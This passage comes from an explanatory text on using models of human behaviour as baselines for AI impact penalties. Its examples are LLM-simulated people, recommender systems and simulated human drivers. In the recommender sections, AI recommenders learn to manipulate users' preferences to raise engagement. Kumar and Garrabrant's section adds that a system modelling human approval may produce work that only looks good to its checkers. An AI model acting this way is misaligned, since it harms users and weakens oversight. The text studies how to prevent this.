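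Interviews and test answers helped, but those simulations still overstated the standardized effects by a median factor of 4.9. The researchers estimate that 37 percent of this inflation (on a logarithmic scale) came from too little variation within each condition. The rest came from overly large differences between conditions, which would directly inflate a penalty. Fine-tuning Qwen on responses from the same experiments reduced the median factor to 1.0, but results varied between experiments. The fine-tuned model predicted twice the actual effect in one experiment and no effect in another where people showed a clear one.

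Longer descriptions can make simulated people less distinct. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues, 2026) started with invented people described only by age and gender, then added education, decision style and background. In a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters, the average distance between the model's internal representations of these people fell from 14.4 to less than 6.

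Distances inside a network are indirect evidence about behavior, but a test on marketing data had a similar result. Models predicted correctly 62 percent of the time from descriptions with only age and gender, compared with 51 percent from detailed customer profiles written by experts. This may not contradict the benefit of interviews, because the profiles described types of people, while the interviews contained facts about real individuals. The models Bhattacharyya and colleagues name, such as GPT-4o, were also older. Inventing details about the colleague to make her more lifelike may well make the prediction worse.

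### Traits fitted to past choices

A designer can look for a description that reproduces what people have done, instead of asking them about themselves. *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI* (Jackson, Manning and colleagues, 2026) describes each person by a few traits, such as altruism and risk aversion, each on a scale from 1 to 5. For the vector (2, 4), for example, the language model is told to play somebody with an altruism of 2 and a risk aversion of 4. Two traits give 25 possible vectors, and three give 125.

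Say a woman gave away 2 of 10 euros in one game and 3 of 10 in another. If the language model gives away 2 and 4 euros with the vector (2, 4), but 5 and 6 with (4, 4), then (2, 4) fits her choices better. The program combines the best-fitting vector with the instructions for a third game to predict what she will do.

They fitted such vectors to 1,734 people who had each played at least five roles in a set of economic games. To test the vectors, they left out a person's choice in one game, fitted the vector to that person's other choices and predicted the missing one. They report that, for almost all participants, the predictions did well compared with statistical models trained on other people's choices in the left-out game. But if choices in one game reveal little about choices in another, those models will also predict poorly, and matching them is not very demanding. Some people needed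 more traits than others, and the fit varied considerably between people.

Because the vector stays the same when the situation changes, it could carry a person's tendencies from the real world into the baseline. It serves much the same purpose as the latent vector in the Boltzmann policy distribution, but a designer can read it. Jackson and colleagues caution that a good fit doesn't show that the traits are a person's real motives. If the colleague has left the plant to the robot for months, the best-fitting vector might make her look careless, and the baseline would then predict that she would neglect the plant even without the robot.

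### Shopping click by click

All of these tests use single answers or short games, but in a rollout, each action changes what the person sees next. Online shops record such sequences. *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses 31,865 real shopping sessions with 230,965 actions, or about seven per session. At each step, a language model receives the session so far and predicts the shopper's next action, such as a search or a click on a product.

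With prompting alone, the models, including DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025), produced the right action at most 11.9 percent of the time. The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from September 2024, on recorded sessions. The records contained people's clicks but not their reasons, so the researchers also trained it on reasons that another language model had made up for each action. The fine-tuned model produced the right action 17.3 percent of the time.

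A shopping page can offer dozens of links and buttons, so 17 percent is far better than chance. But even the fine-tuned model would usually diverge from the real session at the first click, and would then be shopping on pages the real customer never saw. Like other single-step scores, the accuracy figures don't measure this.

Some penalties depend only on how the session ends. The fine-tuned model had an F1 score of 33.9 percent for predicting whether a session ended in a purchase, compared with about 20 percent for prompting alone. The F1 score combines the share of predicted purchases that were real with the share of real purchases that the model predicted. Suppose 20 of 100 sessions end in a purchase, and a model predicts 20 purchases but is right about only seven of them. Its F1 score is 35 percent. Like the simulator for the four plants, it gets the total right but most of the individuals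 wrong. It could estimate how much an AI system changes a shop's total sales, but not which customers the system persuaded to buy something.

These models are old, and newer ones may do better. But improvement isn't certain, since predictions for the games in Park's study were about as weak after two years of progress as before.

### Customers who don't lose patience

Developers of AI assistants also need people to test them on, and often use language models instead. In τ-bench, a widely used test, an AI agent handles customer service requests while a language model plays the customer. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave the customer's role to 451 real people and compared them with 31 language-model simulators. The simulated customers were too cooperative and too similar in style, and they rarely showed the frustration or vagueness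 of real ones. This made the agents' work easier, so their success rates were higher than with real people.

In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues found that an agent's success rate could vary by up to 9 percentage points depending on which language model played the customer.

The models are probably polite and patient for the same reason: developers train them to be helpful assistants, and a helpful assistant doesn't end a conversation early. The simulated players may have stuck too closely to the most profitable choice for a related reason, since developers also train the models to solve problems correctly. People acting as customers or shoppers, or playing a trust game, are often doing something else at the same time or want to be finished.

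If simulated customers are more patient than real ones, the simulation can understate the harm a change does. Suppose an AI system adds five steps to a refund form, and a real customer has a 20 percent chance of giving up at each step. Only 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent, will finish. If a simulated customer has only a 2 percent chance of giving up at each step, about 90 percent will finish. The simulation then predicts about a seventh of the true number of lost refunds, and the AI system's penalty is too small by the same factor.

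### When a new price implies a new shop

A simulator may predict people well in each situation and still get the difference between two situations wrong. Gui and Toubia (2023) explain why in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*. They asked language models whether a customer would buy a product at various prices. When they changed the price in the prompt, the models also changed their assumptions about things the prompt didn't mention, such as the prices of competing products. As a result, the simulated customers hardly reacted to price.

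In an experiment, the researcher sets the price and everything else stays as it was. Let t be the price, u the unstated background and y the decision to buy. The experiment measures

Σᵤ P(u) · P(y | t, u)

while a language model that reads only the price in effect computes

Σᵤ P(u | t) · P(y | t, u)

The difference is that P(u | t) replaces P(u). Language models learn from text in which high prices appear together with expensive shops, so a high price in the prompt makes an expensive shop more likely.

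For example, suppose half of all customers are in an ordinary shop, where a rival drink costs $5, and half are in an expensive one, where it costs $8. Customers compare the drink's price with the rival's. Suppose also that the language model knows exactly how customers behave in each shop, but assumes an ordinary shop with probability 0.9 when it reads a price of $5, and an expensive one with probability 0.9 when it reads $8.

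| | Share buying at $5 | Share buying at $8 | Effect of the higher price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shop | 50% | 10% | −40 points |
| Expensive shop | 90% | 50% | −40 points |
| Experiment in both shops | 70% | 30% | −40 points |
| Language model given only the price | 54% | 46% | −8 points |

The higher price reduces the share of customers the shop keeps by 40 percentage points, but the language model predicts a reduction of 8. Better information about how customers behave wouldn't correct the prediction, because the model in this example already has that information.

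A designer who simulates a baseline by editing a prompt runs the same risk. If the text changes from "a trolley is standing in the corridor" to "the corridor is clear", the model might treat that as evidence of a quiet day when most people work from home. The simulated colleague then doesn't water the plant because she isn't there, and the robot's penalty for parking is too low. The same confounding occurs in records from a robot that clears the corridor only on busy days, but here it arises inside the simulator.

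The first of two remedies Gui and Toubia discuss is to state the background in the prompt, for example that the rival drink costs $5. In the table, this restores the full effect of 40 points for an ordinary shop. But the designer has to think of everything that matters, and whatever the prompt mentions becomes more prominent. A simulated shopper who has just read the rival's price will probably take it into account, though a real one may never look at it.

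The other remedy is to state in the prompt how the price was set, for instance that the shop chose between $5 and $8 at random. The price then carries no information about the shop, so P(u | t) equals P(u) again. Gui and Toubia compared simulations with a real experiment on 40 products and found that revealing the design improved the predictions of every model they tested. However, the result then applies to the experiment that the prompt describes, and $8 may seem more expensive to a simulated shopper who has read that the price could have been $5.

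In the corridor example, the prompt could explain that a coin toss decides each morning whether the trolley is there. It should add that the colleague doesn't know this, since people who know they are in an experiment may behave differently. This gives the trolley's average effect, which is enough to decide in advance whether to park it there. To simulate one particular morning, the designer would have to find out or infer the background, such as whether the colleague was in a hurry, and state it the same way in both prompts. This has the same drawback as the first remedy, because a simulated colleague who has just read that she is in a hurry may hurry more than the real one did.

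The designer can catch some of these problems before anyone relies on the penalty by asking the model, in both versions, about things the trolley can't affect, such as the day of the week or how many people are in the office. If the answers differ, the two simulated mornings differ in more than the trolley.

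## Recommender systems: a learned user model as the baseline in a penalty

A recommender system chooses which videos, articles or products to show each user, and what people see can gradually change what they like. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) trained a model to predict how users' preferences would change under a different recommender, and used this prediction as the baseline in a penalty. An impact penalty needs an estimate of what would have happened otherwise, and here a learned human model supplies it. Micah Carroll had also led the Overcooked study, which used its clones as partners.

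The researchers used only simulated users because they had to know the users' true preferences to check the method, and nobody can observe those preferences in real people.

### Why changing users can pay

A recommender that maximizes engagement over a long period has a reason to change its users, because some preferences are easier to satisfy than others. To study this, Carroll and colleagues represented preferences and items as directions on a circle. The engagement a user gets from an item is the cosine of the angle between the two, which is 1 for a perfect match, 0 at a right angle and −1 for opposites. At each step the recommender shows a slate, which is a mix of item types, and the user picks item x with probability

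P(x | s, u) ∝ s(x) · exp(β · xᵀu)

Here s(x) is the item's share of the slate, u is the user's preference and xᵀu is the engagement. Apart from the factor s(x), this is the Boltzmann-rational formula.

Suppose someone likes cooking videos, and the slate is half cooking and half football, with the two topics at a right angle to each other. They pick cooking 73 percent of the time if β = 1 and 98 percent if β = 4, so the more predictable user engages more with the same slate. In the experiment, β depended on the user's preference, with a peak of 1 at 80° and a peak of 4 at 270°. Users started at around 130°, so a recommender that planned ahead could gain by moving them all the way to 270°.

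The rules for how preferences change come from an economic theory that Bernheim and colleagues published in 2021. The simulated users drift towards preferences that they expect their feed to satisfy, but give a weight of 0.9 to the ones they already have. They also overestimate whatever is common in the feed, by cubing each item's share, so a moderately lopsided feed can have a large effect. For example, after a slate with 60 percent cooking and 40 percent football, they expect 77 percent cooking in future.

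### From clicks to preferences

The learned user model knows none of these rules. It is a small transformer that receives the slates and choices so far and outputs a probability distribution over the user's next preference. Its training data contain no preferences, only slates and choices. To get a prediction that the data can confirm, the researchers combined the network's output with the choice formula, which they assumed to be known:

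P(next choice) = Σᵤ P(choice | u, slate) · P(u | history)

Training then makes the recorded choices as probable as possible. This is behavioral cloning with an estimate of preferences in the middle.

The slate has to be part of the input because a click is hard to interpret without knowing the alternatives. Suppose a user is equally likely to be a cooking fan or a football fan, and β is 1. If the user picks a cooking video from an evenly split slate, the probability that they are a cooking fan rises to 73 percent. If 90 percent of the slate was cooking videos, it rises only to 56 percent.

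The assumed formula is also needed because the same choices can come from different preferences. Even with the formula, two models with the same cross-entropy on the next click can give different penalties. For example, a model that assigns equal probability to the user being a cooking fan or a football fan predicts a 50 percent chance of cooking from an even slate, and so does one that puts all its probability on a taste halfway between. But the average engagement from a cooking video is 0.5 under the first model and 0.71 under the second. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this problem, though it caused no trouble in their experiments.

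They also gave the model a choice formula with the wrong values of β. Its estimates stayed close to the best possible ones, but got worse as the values moved further from the correct ones. Formulas that were further off also predicted held-out choices less well, so a designer could compare formulas by how well they predict real clicks. But this check can't catch every error, because a wrong model can fit the recorded choices exactly, as it did for the espresso drinker.

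### Simulating another recommender

Once trained, the model can predict what would happen if a user switched to a new recommender:

1. The network takes the user's real history and gives probabilities for their next preference.
2. The new recommender picks a slate, using the same history.
3. The choice formula turns the preference probabilities and the slate into choice probabilities, and the program samples a choice.
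4. The program adds the slate and the choice to the history, as if they had really happened, and returns to step 1.

The program repeats the rollout many times and averages the predicted preferences at each step. In one check, the researchers simulated 1,000 new users with a recommender that picked items at random. The predicted spread of preferences over time looked similar to the true one.

This procedure forecasts what happens from now on. It doesn't account for how the old recommender has already affected the user, so a penalty needs the counterfactual version, in which the other recommender has served the user from the first day. Carroll and colleagues use two further networks for this. The first infers the user's starting preferences from all their later behavior, and the second uses those preferences to simulate the user's history with the other recommender.

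This follows the same pattern as Pearl's abduction, action and prediction, but the abduction recovers only the user's starting preferences, not other facts about the user, such as what they expected from their feed. The counterfactual network was somewhat less accurate than the others. The researchers attribute this to errors in the inferred starting preferences and to the switch to a recommender that wasn't in the training data.

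### A random feed as the natural course

Carroll and colleagues decide which preference changes are acceptable by defining "safe shifts" and treating any large departure from them as suspect. One safe shift is no change, which makes the user's starting preference the baseline. This baseline is crude because people also change their minds for good reasons.

Their other baseline is the natural preference shift, which is ideally how someone's preferences would develop if they could see all the available content and choose freely from it. Nobody can collect data on such a person, so the researchers approximate this with how preferences would develop under a random recommender, whose slates have the same mix of items as the whole catalogue.

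The baseline was easier to compute in the experiments than in the general procedure because a random recommender shows the same mix at every step, whatever the user does. The researchers could therefore skip the rollout and train the network to output the natural preferences at any time step directly. This keeps single-step errors from compounding, but it works only if the baseline recommender ignores its users. Using last year's recommender as the baseline, for example, would need the full rollout.

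The training data also suited this baseline. The dataset had 10,000 simulated trajectories of ten steps each, with 7,500 for training and the rest for validation. In half of them, the recommender picked a random slate from a set in which each slate concentrated on one kind of content. In the other half, it showed the catalogue's own mix 80 percent of the time. About 40 percent of all recorded steps therefore used the slate that defines the baseline. A platform that has always personalized its feed would have far fewer such records.

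### The penalty, term by term

Let uₜ be the user's preference at step t with the recommender in training, u₀ the starting preference and nₜ the natural preference at that step. The recommender maximizes the expected value of

Σₜ xₜᵀuₜ − ν₁ · Σₜ (xₜᵀuₜ − xₜᵀu₀) − ν₂ · Σₜ (xₜᵀuₜ − xₜᵀnₜ)

The first term is ordinary engagement, which doesn't depend on how the user came to like the items. The second penalizes departure from the starting preference, measured by how much more the user enjoys the chosen items than they would have at the start. The third does the same for the natural preference. The weights ν₁ and ν₂ set the strength of each penalty.

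Collecting the terms and dividing by 1 − ν₁ − ν₂ gives a simpler form:

Σₜ (xₜᵀuₜ + w₁ · xₜᵀu₀ + w₂ · xₜᵀnₜ)

If ν₁ and ν₂ are both one third, w₁ and w₂ are both 1. The experiments used these equal weights, so the recommender's reward was highest for items that matched the user's past preferences, their current ones, and the ones they would have had.

For example, suppose a recommender moves a user's preference from 130° to 270° and then shows them an item at 270°, while a random feed would have moved the preference to 80°. The item scores 1 for current engagement, −0.77 for the starting preference and −0.98 for the natural one, a total of −0.75. If the preference had instead moved to 105° and the user had picked an item there, the scores would be 1, 0.91 and 0.91, a total of 2.81.

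This measure can be negative, so it isn't a true distance. It also gives a recommender a bonus for showing items that a user would have liked better at the start than they do now, even if the user's preferences have moved a long way.

The other is that a random recommender can be penalized for departing from itself. Suppose a random feed turns undecided users into cooking fans or football fans with equal probability. With β = 1, a cooking fan gets an average engagement of 0.73 from an even slate. The baseline preference is equally likely to be cooking or football, which gives 0.5, so the distance is 0.23 per step. The idle robot had the same problem when a program drew the colleague's choice separately in each branch.

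### What the penalty did with the true dynamics

Carroll and colleagues first used the simulated users' true rules in both training and evaluation, so that they could test the penalty without errors from the learned model. They compared a reinforcement learner that planned ahead with a myopic recommender that maximized only its immediate reward.

| Score | Myopic | Planning ahead | Myopic, penalized | Planning ahead, penalized |
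|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement with current preferences | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| With starting preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| With natural preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the recommender that planned ahead got the most engagement and moved users' preferences far from where they started. The myopic recommender moved them in the same direction, but less. With the penalty, the planning recommender kept preferences much closer to both baselines. It also received the bonus for a negative distance, because its items suited users' starting preferences (6.21) better than their current preferences (5.28).

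The sum is a weak measure of success because the penalized recommender was trained to maximize it. Its rise from 6.33 to 16.05 mainly shows that the training worked. The better evidence is that users' preferences stayed visibly closer to the natural ones. Engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, or about 30 percent. The paper describes this loss as slight, but a company that depends on engagement is unlikely to agree.

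### What the learned model got wrong

A real designer wouldn't know the true rules, so the researchers repeated the experiment with the learned user model. They used it both to train new recommenders in simulation and to estimate the scores.

| Planning recommender | True sum | Sum estimated by the learned model |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the true dynamics, no penalty | 6.33 | 8.91 |
| Trained on the true dynamics, penalized | 16.05 | 14.87 |
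| Trained in the learned model, no penalty | 3.36 | 7.17 |
| Trained in the learned model, penalized | 15.52 | 15.15 |

The most encouraging result is the 15.52 for the recommender trained entirely in the learned model, with a penalty based on that model's own baseline. It did almost as well on the true users as a recommender trained on them directly. The estimates also correctly place both penalized recommenders well above both unpenalized ones.

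However, the model's scores for the unpenalized recommenders were too high, for example 8.91 instead of 6.33. It also reversed the order of the two penalized ones, giving the higher score to the one trained inside it. The difference is small, but it is in the direction we would expect when the same model is used to both train and evaluate a system.

The individual scores show a larger problem. For the unpenalized recommender trained on the true dynamics, engagement was 7.49 with current preferences and −1.09 with natural ones, a gap of 8.6. The learned model estimated this gap at 3.5. For the penalized version, it estimated a gap of 1.5, but the true gap was 0.7. No single change to the penalty's weight would correct both errors, because the model underestimated the first gap and overestimated the second.

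Such a model may be good enough for choosing between two recommenders that differ a lot. Using it with a fixed threshold is riskier. If a regulator used this model to approve every recommender with a sum above 8, the regulator would approve one whose true sum is 6.33.

The researchers caution that real users' preferences probably change in more complicated ways, partly through their beliefs about the world, so learning them could take much more varied data. They also set up the experiment so that a recommender would gain from manipulating people, which may not be true of every platform.

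### Is a random feed the same as no recommender?

Without a recommender, people would search for things to watch, follow links from friends, subscribe to channels they like, or do something other than watch. A random feed takes these choices away and shows them things they would never have looked for. The simulated users also couldn't leave, because they had to pick an item from every slate. Carroll and colleagues point out that adding an option to pick nothing would solve this part of the problem.

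A random feed also favors whatever the catalogue contains most of. The experiment's catalogue had equal amounts of every kind of content, so the mix favored none of them, although users with the random feed still drifted towards the peak at 80°. If 70 percent of a real catalogue were celebrity news, users who overestimated common items as the simulated users do would expect 93 percent and might drift towards celebrity news. If producers had made that much celebrity news because earlier recommenders promoted it, the "natural" baseline would include the effects of those recommenders.

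The random recommender has the practical advantage that a company could collect real data for the baseline by giving random feeds to some volunteers and recording what they click on. It could also give other volunteers only a search box and no feed. If the two groups' choices developed in similar ways, the random feed would be a reasonable stand-in for having no feed.

### Three versions of what would have happened

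Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, use natural preferences in another way. They call part of an environment, such as a person's political beliefs, delicate if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate. They calculate the agent's reward as if the delicate part had followed its natural course, whatever the agent does to it, so the agent has nothing to gain from manipulating it.

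In one example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1, and the short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the short way. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short way. If the calculation assumes that the person stays on the path, pushing them doesn't help, and the agent goes the long way. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent will take the short way.

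The designer has to choose what counts as the natural course, and Farquhar and colleagues suggest three options. They tested all three on simulated recommenders with ten types of users and ten types of articles.

| Natural course | What the designer needs | Version in the test |
|---|---|---|
| What would happen under a trusted policy | A good simulation of the whole system, including people | A recommender that picks topics at random |
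| What a rule for ordinary drift predicts | Knowledge of how people usually change | Each user's favorite topic becomes slightly more of a favorite at every step |
| No change | A record of the current state, and reason to expect little change | The initial preferences |

The first baseline is the most principled and depends most on a human model. In the test, all three slowed the drift in preferences by similar amounts without much loss of accuracy, and the first was only marginally better. This suggests that a crude baseline can sometimes provide most of the benefit, though the users in this test followed a simple rule of becoming more interested in whatever they saw.

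Some drift also remained in the test when the recommender was random, so the random feed that Carroll and colleagues use as a reference point can itself change people. Farquhar and colleagues stress that removing the incentive to manipulate is enough only if the delicate state is stable, meaning that unintended effects on it are unlikely to be harmful. Their simulated users weren't stable, because even an accurate recommender with no incentive to change them kept reinforcing their tastes.

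The trolley in the corridor shows how this differs from an impact penalty. The robot earns 6 for parking whether or not the plant survives, so it has no incentive to kill the plant. Calculating its reward as if the plant had followed its natural course would therefore change nothing. The robot would still park, and only a penalty for the dead plant could stop it.

In return, the path-specific method can work with a less accurate human model. It removes the incentive to manipulate as long as the assumed natural course doesn't depend on the agent's action, even if the assumption is inaccurate. An impact penalty with the same inaccurate baseline would penalize the agent's effects by the wrong amount.

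### A model that can also teach manipulation

In the experiment by Carroll and colleagues, the unpenalized recommender that trained in the learned model never interacted with the true users, yet it learned to manipulate them. Its engagement score with natural preferences was −1.83, lower than the −1.09 of the recommender that had trained on the true dynamics. This shows a risk of the method, since a simulator built from records of ordinary clicks was enough for a system to learn manipulation. The recommender that avoided manipulation trained in the same simulator, with two more terms in its reward.

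In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Kumar and Garrabrant, of DeepMind and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, warned that modeling people is very close to manipulating them "in design space". A small mistake could turn one into the other. The published pseudocode for the recommender's reward happens to illustrate this. It adds the distance from the safe preferences, whereas the objective subtracts it. The results fit the subtraction, so the addition is presumably a misprint, but a program that followed the pseudocode literally would reward the recommender for shifting its users' preferences.

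Kumar and Garrabrant also worry that an AI system's work is harder to check if the system models people. Suppose a system designs a city's transit network, and experts find the design convincing. If the system has no information about people, the experts' approval is good evidence that the network will work. If it has a model of what people approve of, it may have found a design that merely looks good to them. They compare this to a student who prepares for a test by studying past papers, which makes the score weaker evidence of how well the student knows the subject. When the learned user model favored the recommender trained inside it, that was a mild case of an audit that isn't independent.

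They give further reasons for caution. If a system contains an accurate account of what people value, others could gain control over it by threatening those values. A sufficiently detailed simulation of a person might also have experiences that matter morally, although it is hard to imagine this of the small network that predicts clicks. They want more safety research that doesn't rely on human models, and count impact measures among the existing examples. But they say such measures make most sense for agents acting in the real world, which will probably need human models anyway. An impact measure also needs a human model itself if its inaction baseline includes people.

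Avoiding human models has serious drawbacks, several of which Kumar and Garrabrant concede. A system that knows little about people can't easily work out what they want from a vague request, and even a transit network is hard to specify without describing its passengers. Critics go further and argue that a useful system must contain a lot of information about human wishes, so leaving it out limits what the system can do. Developers who accept that limit may lose to competitors who don't. Human feedback on how a system reasons also gives it information about people, but the feedback could prevent more harm than the information causes.

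Supporters of the original position can reasonably answer that it may be easier to check that a system isn't reasoning about people at all than to check whether its reasoning about them is manipulative. That check is possible for a system that designs materials or proves theorems, but not for a recommender, whose purpose is to predict what people will click on.

A compromise may be possible for a baseline, because predicting what people do without the AI takes less knowledge than predicting how they respond to everything it might do. A model trained only on users with random feeds could supply natural preferences while containing little information about which slates change people's minds. The black-box driving model trained only on a driver alone on the road had the same kind of limitation, which was a weakness for a robot planning to merge but would be useful in a baseline model. An auditor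 could compare the random-feed model's predictions with what users came to prefer, without giving the recommender a simulator to train on. The recommender would still learn about people from its own users, so this approach would only avoid giving it more information.

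## Driving: what a human driver would have done

When a self-driving car hits somebody, people ask whether a human driver would have done better. Waymo, a driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, already uses simulated human drivers as a benchmark to answer this, and a United Nations regulation uses one to judge which crashes an automated car should avoid.

In this comparison, a person takes over the AI system's job, whereas an inaction baseline removes the robot's trolley from the corridor. The model has to predict how that person would drive, and the simulation must also include how everyone else on the road would behave.

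### Response time from surprise

*Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (2022), by Scanlon, Kusano and two other Waymo researchers, compares the company's software with a simulated driver called NIEON. The name stands for a non-impaired driver with eyes on the conflict. A conflict is a situation where someone must brake or swerve urgently to prevent a crash.

It is hard to measure how quickly people respond on a real road, because it's often unclear when to start the clock. If the car ahead slows down gradually, no single moment tells the driver to brake. NIEON's clock starts when something violates the driver's expectations:

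1. An analyst writes down what the driver expects at first, such as that the car ahead will keep moving, and the surprising alternative, such as that it is braking hard.
2. The analyst marks when the evidence for the alternative begins and when it is complete. The time between the two is the ramp-up time.
3. A statistical model, fitted to recordings of real driving, turns the ramp-up time into a response time.

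Suppose a driver's response time were 0.5 seconds plus half the ramp-up time. The driver would respond after 0.6 seconds to a car that brakes abruptly, with a ramp-up time of 0.2 seconds, and after 1.5 seconds to one that slows over 2 seconds. A model with a fixed response time of 1 second would respond too late in the first case and too early in the second. Waymo's *Benchmarking AV Safety* criticizes traditional methods for this fault.

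NIEON uses only one response time for each situation, although people's response times vary. If half of all drivers respond in 0.8 seconds and half in 1.6, a simulated driver who always responds in 1.2 seconds will avoid every crash that leaves 1.3 seconds to respond, but half of the real drivers would crash.

When NIEON brakes, its deceleration rises by 30 m/s² per second until it reaches 8.3 m/s², which takes 0.28 seconds. From 30 mph, it stops about 13 meters after it starts to brake. The program also simulates braking while swerving to the left and to the right, and discards any swerve that would take the car off the road or into a fixed object. The researchers based the braking figures and two of the four steering limits on what people did in recorded crashes and near-crashes. They derived the other two from the steering geometry of Waymo's car and, for one of them, also from a speed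 at which most drivers can turn the wheel in an emergency.

### The driver in the UN rules

UN Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, covers automated cars that keep their lane on motorways. Its guidance models how a competent and careful human driver would respond to situations such as another car cutting in. This driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, then 0.6 seconds to reach a deceleration of 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s². If this driver could have prevented a crash, the automated car is expected to prevent it too.

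At 60 km/h, the UN driver travels 19 meters before braking and another 23 while braking. NIEON brakes harder and reaches full force sooner, so it needs only 19 meters to brake to a stop, but the distance it travels before braking depends on the situation. Scanlon and colleagues criticize fixed response times for not reflecting how quickly a situation develops.

The UN driver has the advantage that anyone can calculate what it would do. NIEON's response depends on statistical models that Waymo fitted and on where an analyst marks the start of the surprise. If two analysts mark it 0.2 seconds apart, a car going 60 km/h travels 3.3 meters in between.

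### Sixteen conflicts in Chandler

Scanlon and colleagues tested NIEON on fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, where Waymo runs taxis. An engineering firm that didn't know what the work was for reconstructed 91 of the city's 107 fatal crashes from 2008 to 2017, using police reports, photographs and data recorders. The researchers excluded vehicles unlike Waymo's and roads where its taxis couldn't drive, which left 72 crashes.

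They then had Waymo's software drive in place of one of the people involved. They adjusted the timing so that both parties would still approach the crash site together, but otherwise let the software drive as it normally would. The other party followed the reconstructed path. This keeps whatever made that driver run a red light, much as a counterfactual simulation reuses recorded chance factors, but it means that the driver can't react to anything the software does differently.

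In 52 simulations, the software replaced the person whose unexpected action had led to the crash. It never repeated the action, so no crash followed. In the other 39, it replaced the person who had to respond. Three of those were rear-end crashes that the car in front could not avoid. In 20 more, the software prevented the crash without an urgent maneuver, for example by slowing down early. The researchers simulated the remaining 16 conflicts again, with NIEON taking over once the conflict had begun.

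| Result in the 16 conflicts | NIEON | Waymo's software |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes prevented | 10 (62.5%) | 12 (75%) |
| Reduction in the risk of serious injury | 84% | 93% |
| Intersection crashes prevented | 3 of 9 | 5 of 9 |
| Pedestrian, cyclist and head-on crashes prevented | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 |

The systems differ by only two crashes in the first row. If they were equally good, the software would do better in both crashes a quarter of the time by chance. The injury figures are better evidence, since the software had a lower injury risk in all six crashes that NIEON failed to prevent. But all six involved somebody turning left across traffic, so they mostly test one skill. NIEON had not begun to brake or swerve before impact in three of them, and the researchers attribute the software's lead mainly to its earlier responses.

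NIEON starts with the software's speed and position at the beginning of the conflict. In one crash, the original driver had been traveling just below the speed limit, while the software drove at the limit. NIEON couldn't lose the extra speed in time, so its risk of serious injury was slightly higher than the original driver's.

The test therefore measures only reflexes. NIEON benefits if the software has been cautious, but if the software has been driving too fast for the conditions, NIEON has the same handicap and the comparison hides the mistake. Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest a separate model of how people avoid getting into conflicts.

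They also point out that no human driver always pays attention. Police had reported that many of the drivers in these crashes were impaired, so NIEON doesn't predict what those drivers would have done on a second try. Instead it sets a standard, which a baseline for an impact penalty normally wouldn't do.

### The Reference Driver

In June 2026, Waymo announced the Reference Driver, or ReD, a successor to NIEON. The research behind it appears in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2025), which *Nature Communications* has since published. Four of the seven authors work at Waymo and the others at Delft University of Technology.

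NIEON responds once, with a maneuver that follows fixed formulas. ReD can change its mind as the situation develops. At every time step it goes through these stages:

1. It estimates the other car's position and speed from how large the car looks and how fast it is growing in view. It can't detect growth below a certain threshold, so it notices a distant car braking later than a near one.
2. It imagines many possible paths for the other car. At first it favors those that follow the rules of the road, but once the other car has broken a rule, it takes further violations more seriously.
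3. It judges how badly its current plan would turn out on those paths, and adds this to a running total of surprise.
4. If the total reaches a threshold, it samples a limited number of new plans and picks the best one it finds. Otherwise it continues with the old plan.

The running total E is what delays the response. At each step,

E ← E + λ · surprise

and ReD makes a new plan when E reaches 1, with λ setting how quickly surprise builds up. If a mild threat adds 0.1 per step, ReD takes ten steps to respond, while a threat that adds 0.5 takes two.

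"Best" means the lowest expected free energy, a quantity from a neuroscience theory called active inference. For ReD, a plan has low expected free energy if it probably avoids a crash, stays in lane, keeps up speed and doesn't require harsh braking or steering. Producing useful information also lowers a plan's expected free energy, but removing this factor made little difference in the tests.

In one simulation, ReD follows another car at 15 m/s, 1.5 seconds behind it. The car in front brakes hard. ReD takes 0.6 seconds to perceive this and another 0.6 for enough surprise to build up. It then takes 0.2 seconds to move its foot to the brake, for a total response time of 1.4 seconds.

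### How well it matches people

Schumann and colleagues compared ReD with people in three situations.

| Situation | Human data | Simulations | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car ahead brakes | Pooled results of earlier studies | 896 | Response times follow the human trend |
| An oncoming car enters the driver's lane | 21 or 22 people in each of three versions | 64 per version | ReD escapes in the same direction as most people, and usually crashes where most people do |
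| A car turns right into the driver's path without yielding | 26 people in each of two versions | 96 per version | Median response times are generally within 0.2 seconds |

The last row is the most convincing because the researchers adjusted ReD's settings by hand to fit the first two situations, then used the same settings for the third. The people in the second and third situations used driving simulators and may have driven differently on a real road.

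The medium-angle version of the oncoming-car test was the hardest, because drivers couldn't tell where the other car would go. ReD crashed in 82.3 percent of those simulations. Letting it consider ten times as many plans reduced this to 51.6 percent. Removing its uncertainty about the other car's path let it avoid every crash in both the second and third situations. This improved ReD's driving but made it a worse model of people, a fault that self-play agents also had in Overcooked.

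ReD also has faults. When the oncoming car only partly entered the lane, ReD typically steered at least half a second later than people did. Its response times also varied less than theirs, probably because every simulated driver had the same settings. In one version of the turning-car test, about a tenth of the participants crashed without any noticeable reaction, perhaps because of distraction, which ReD does not simulate.

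In its announcement, Waymo calls ReD a benchmark for a careful and competent human driver. But the researchers tuned it to match ordinary participants, most of whom crashed in the hardest version of the oncoming-car test. An automated car that beats ReD in that version did better than typical people who were probably paying attention, and a regulator might reasonably expect more of a careful driver.

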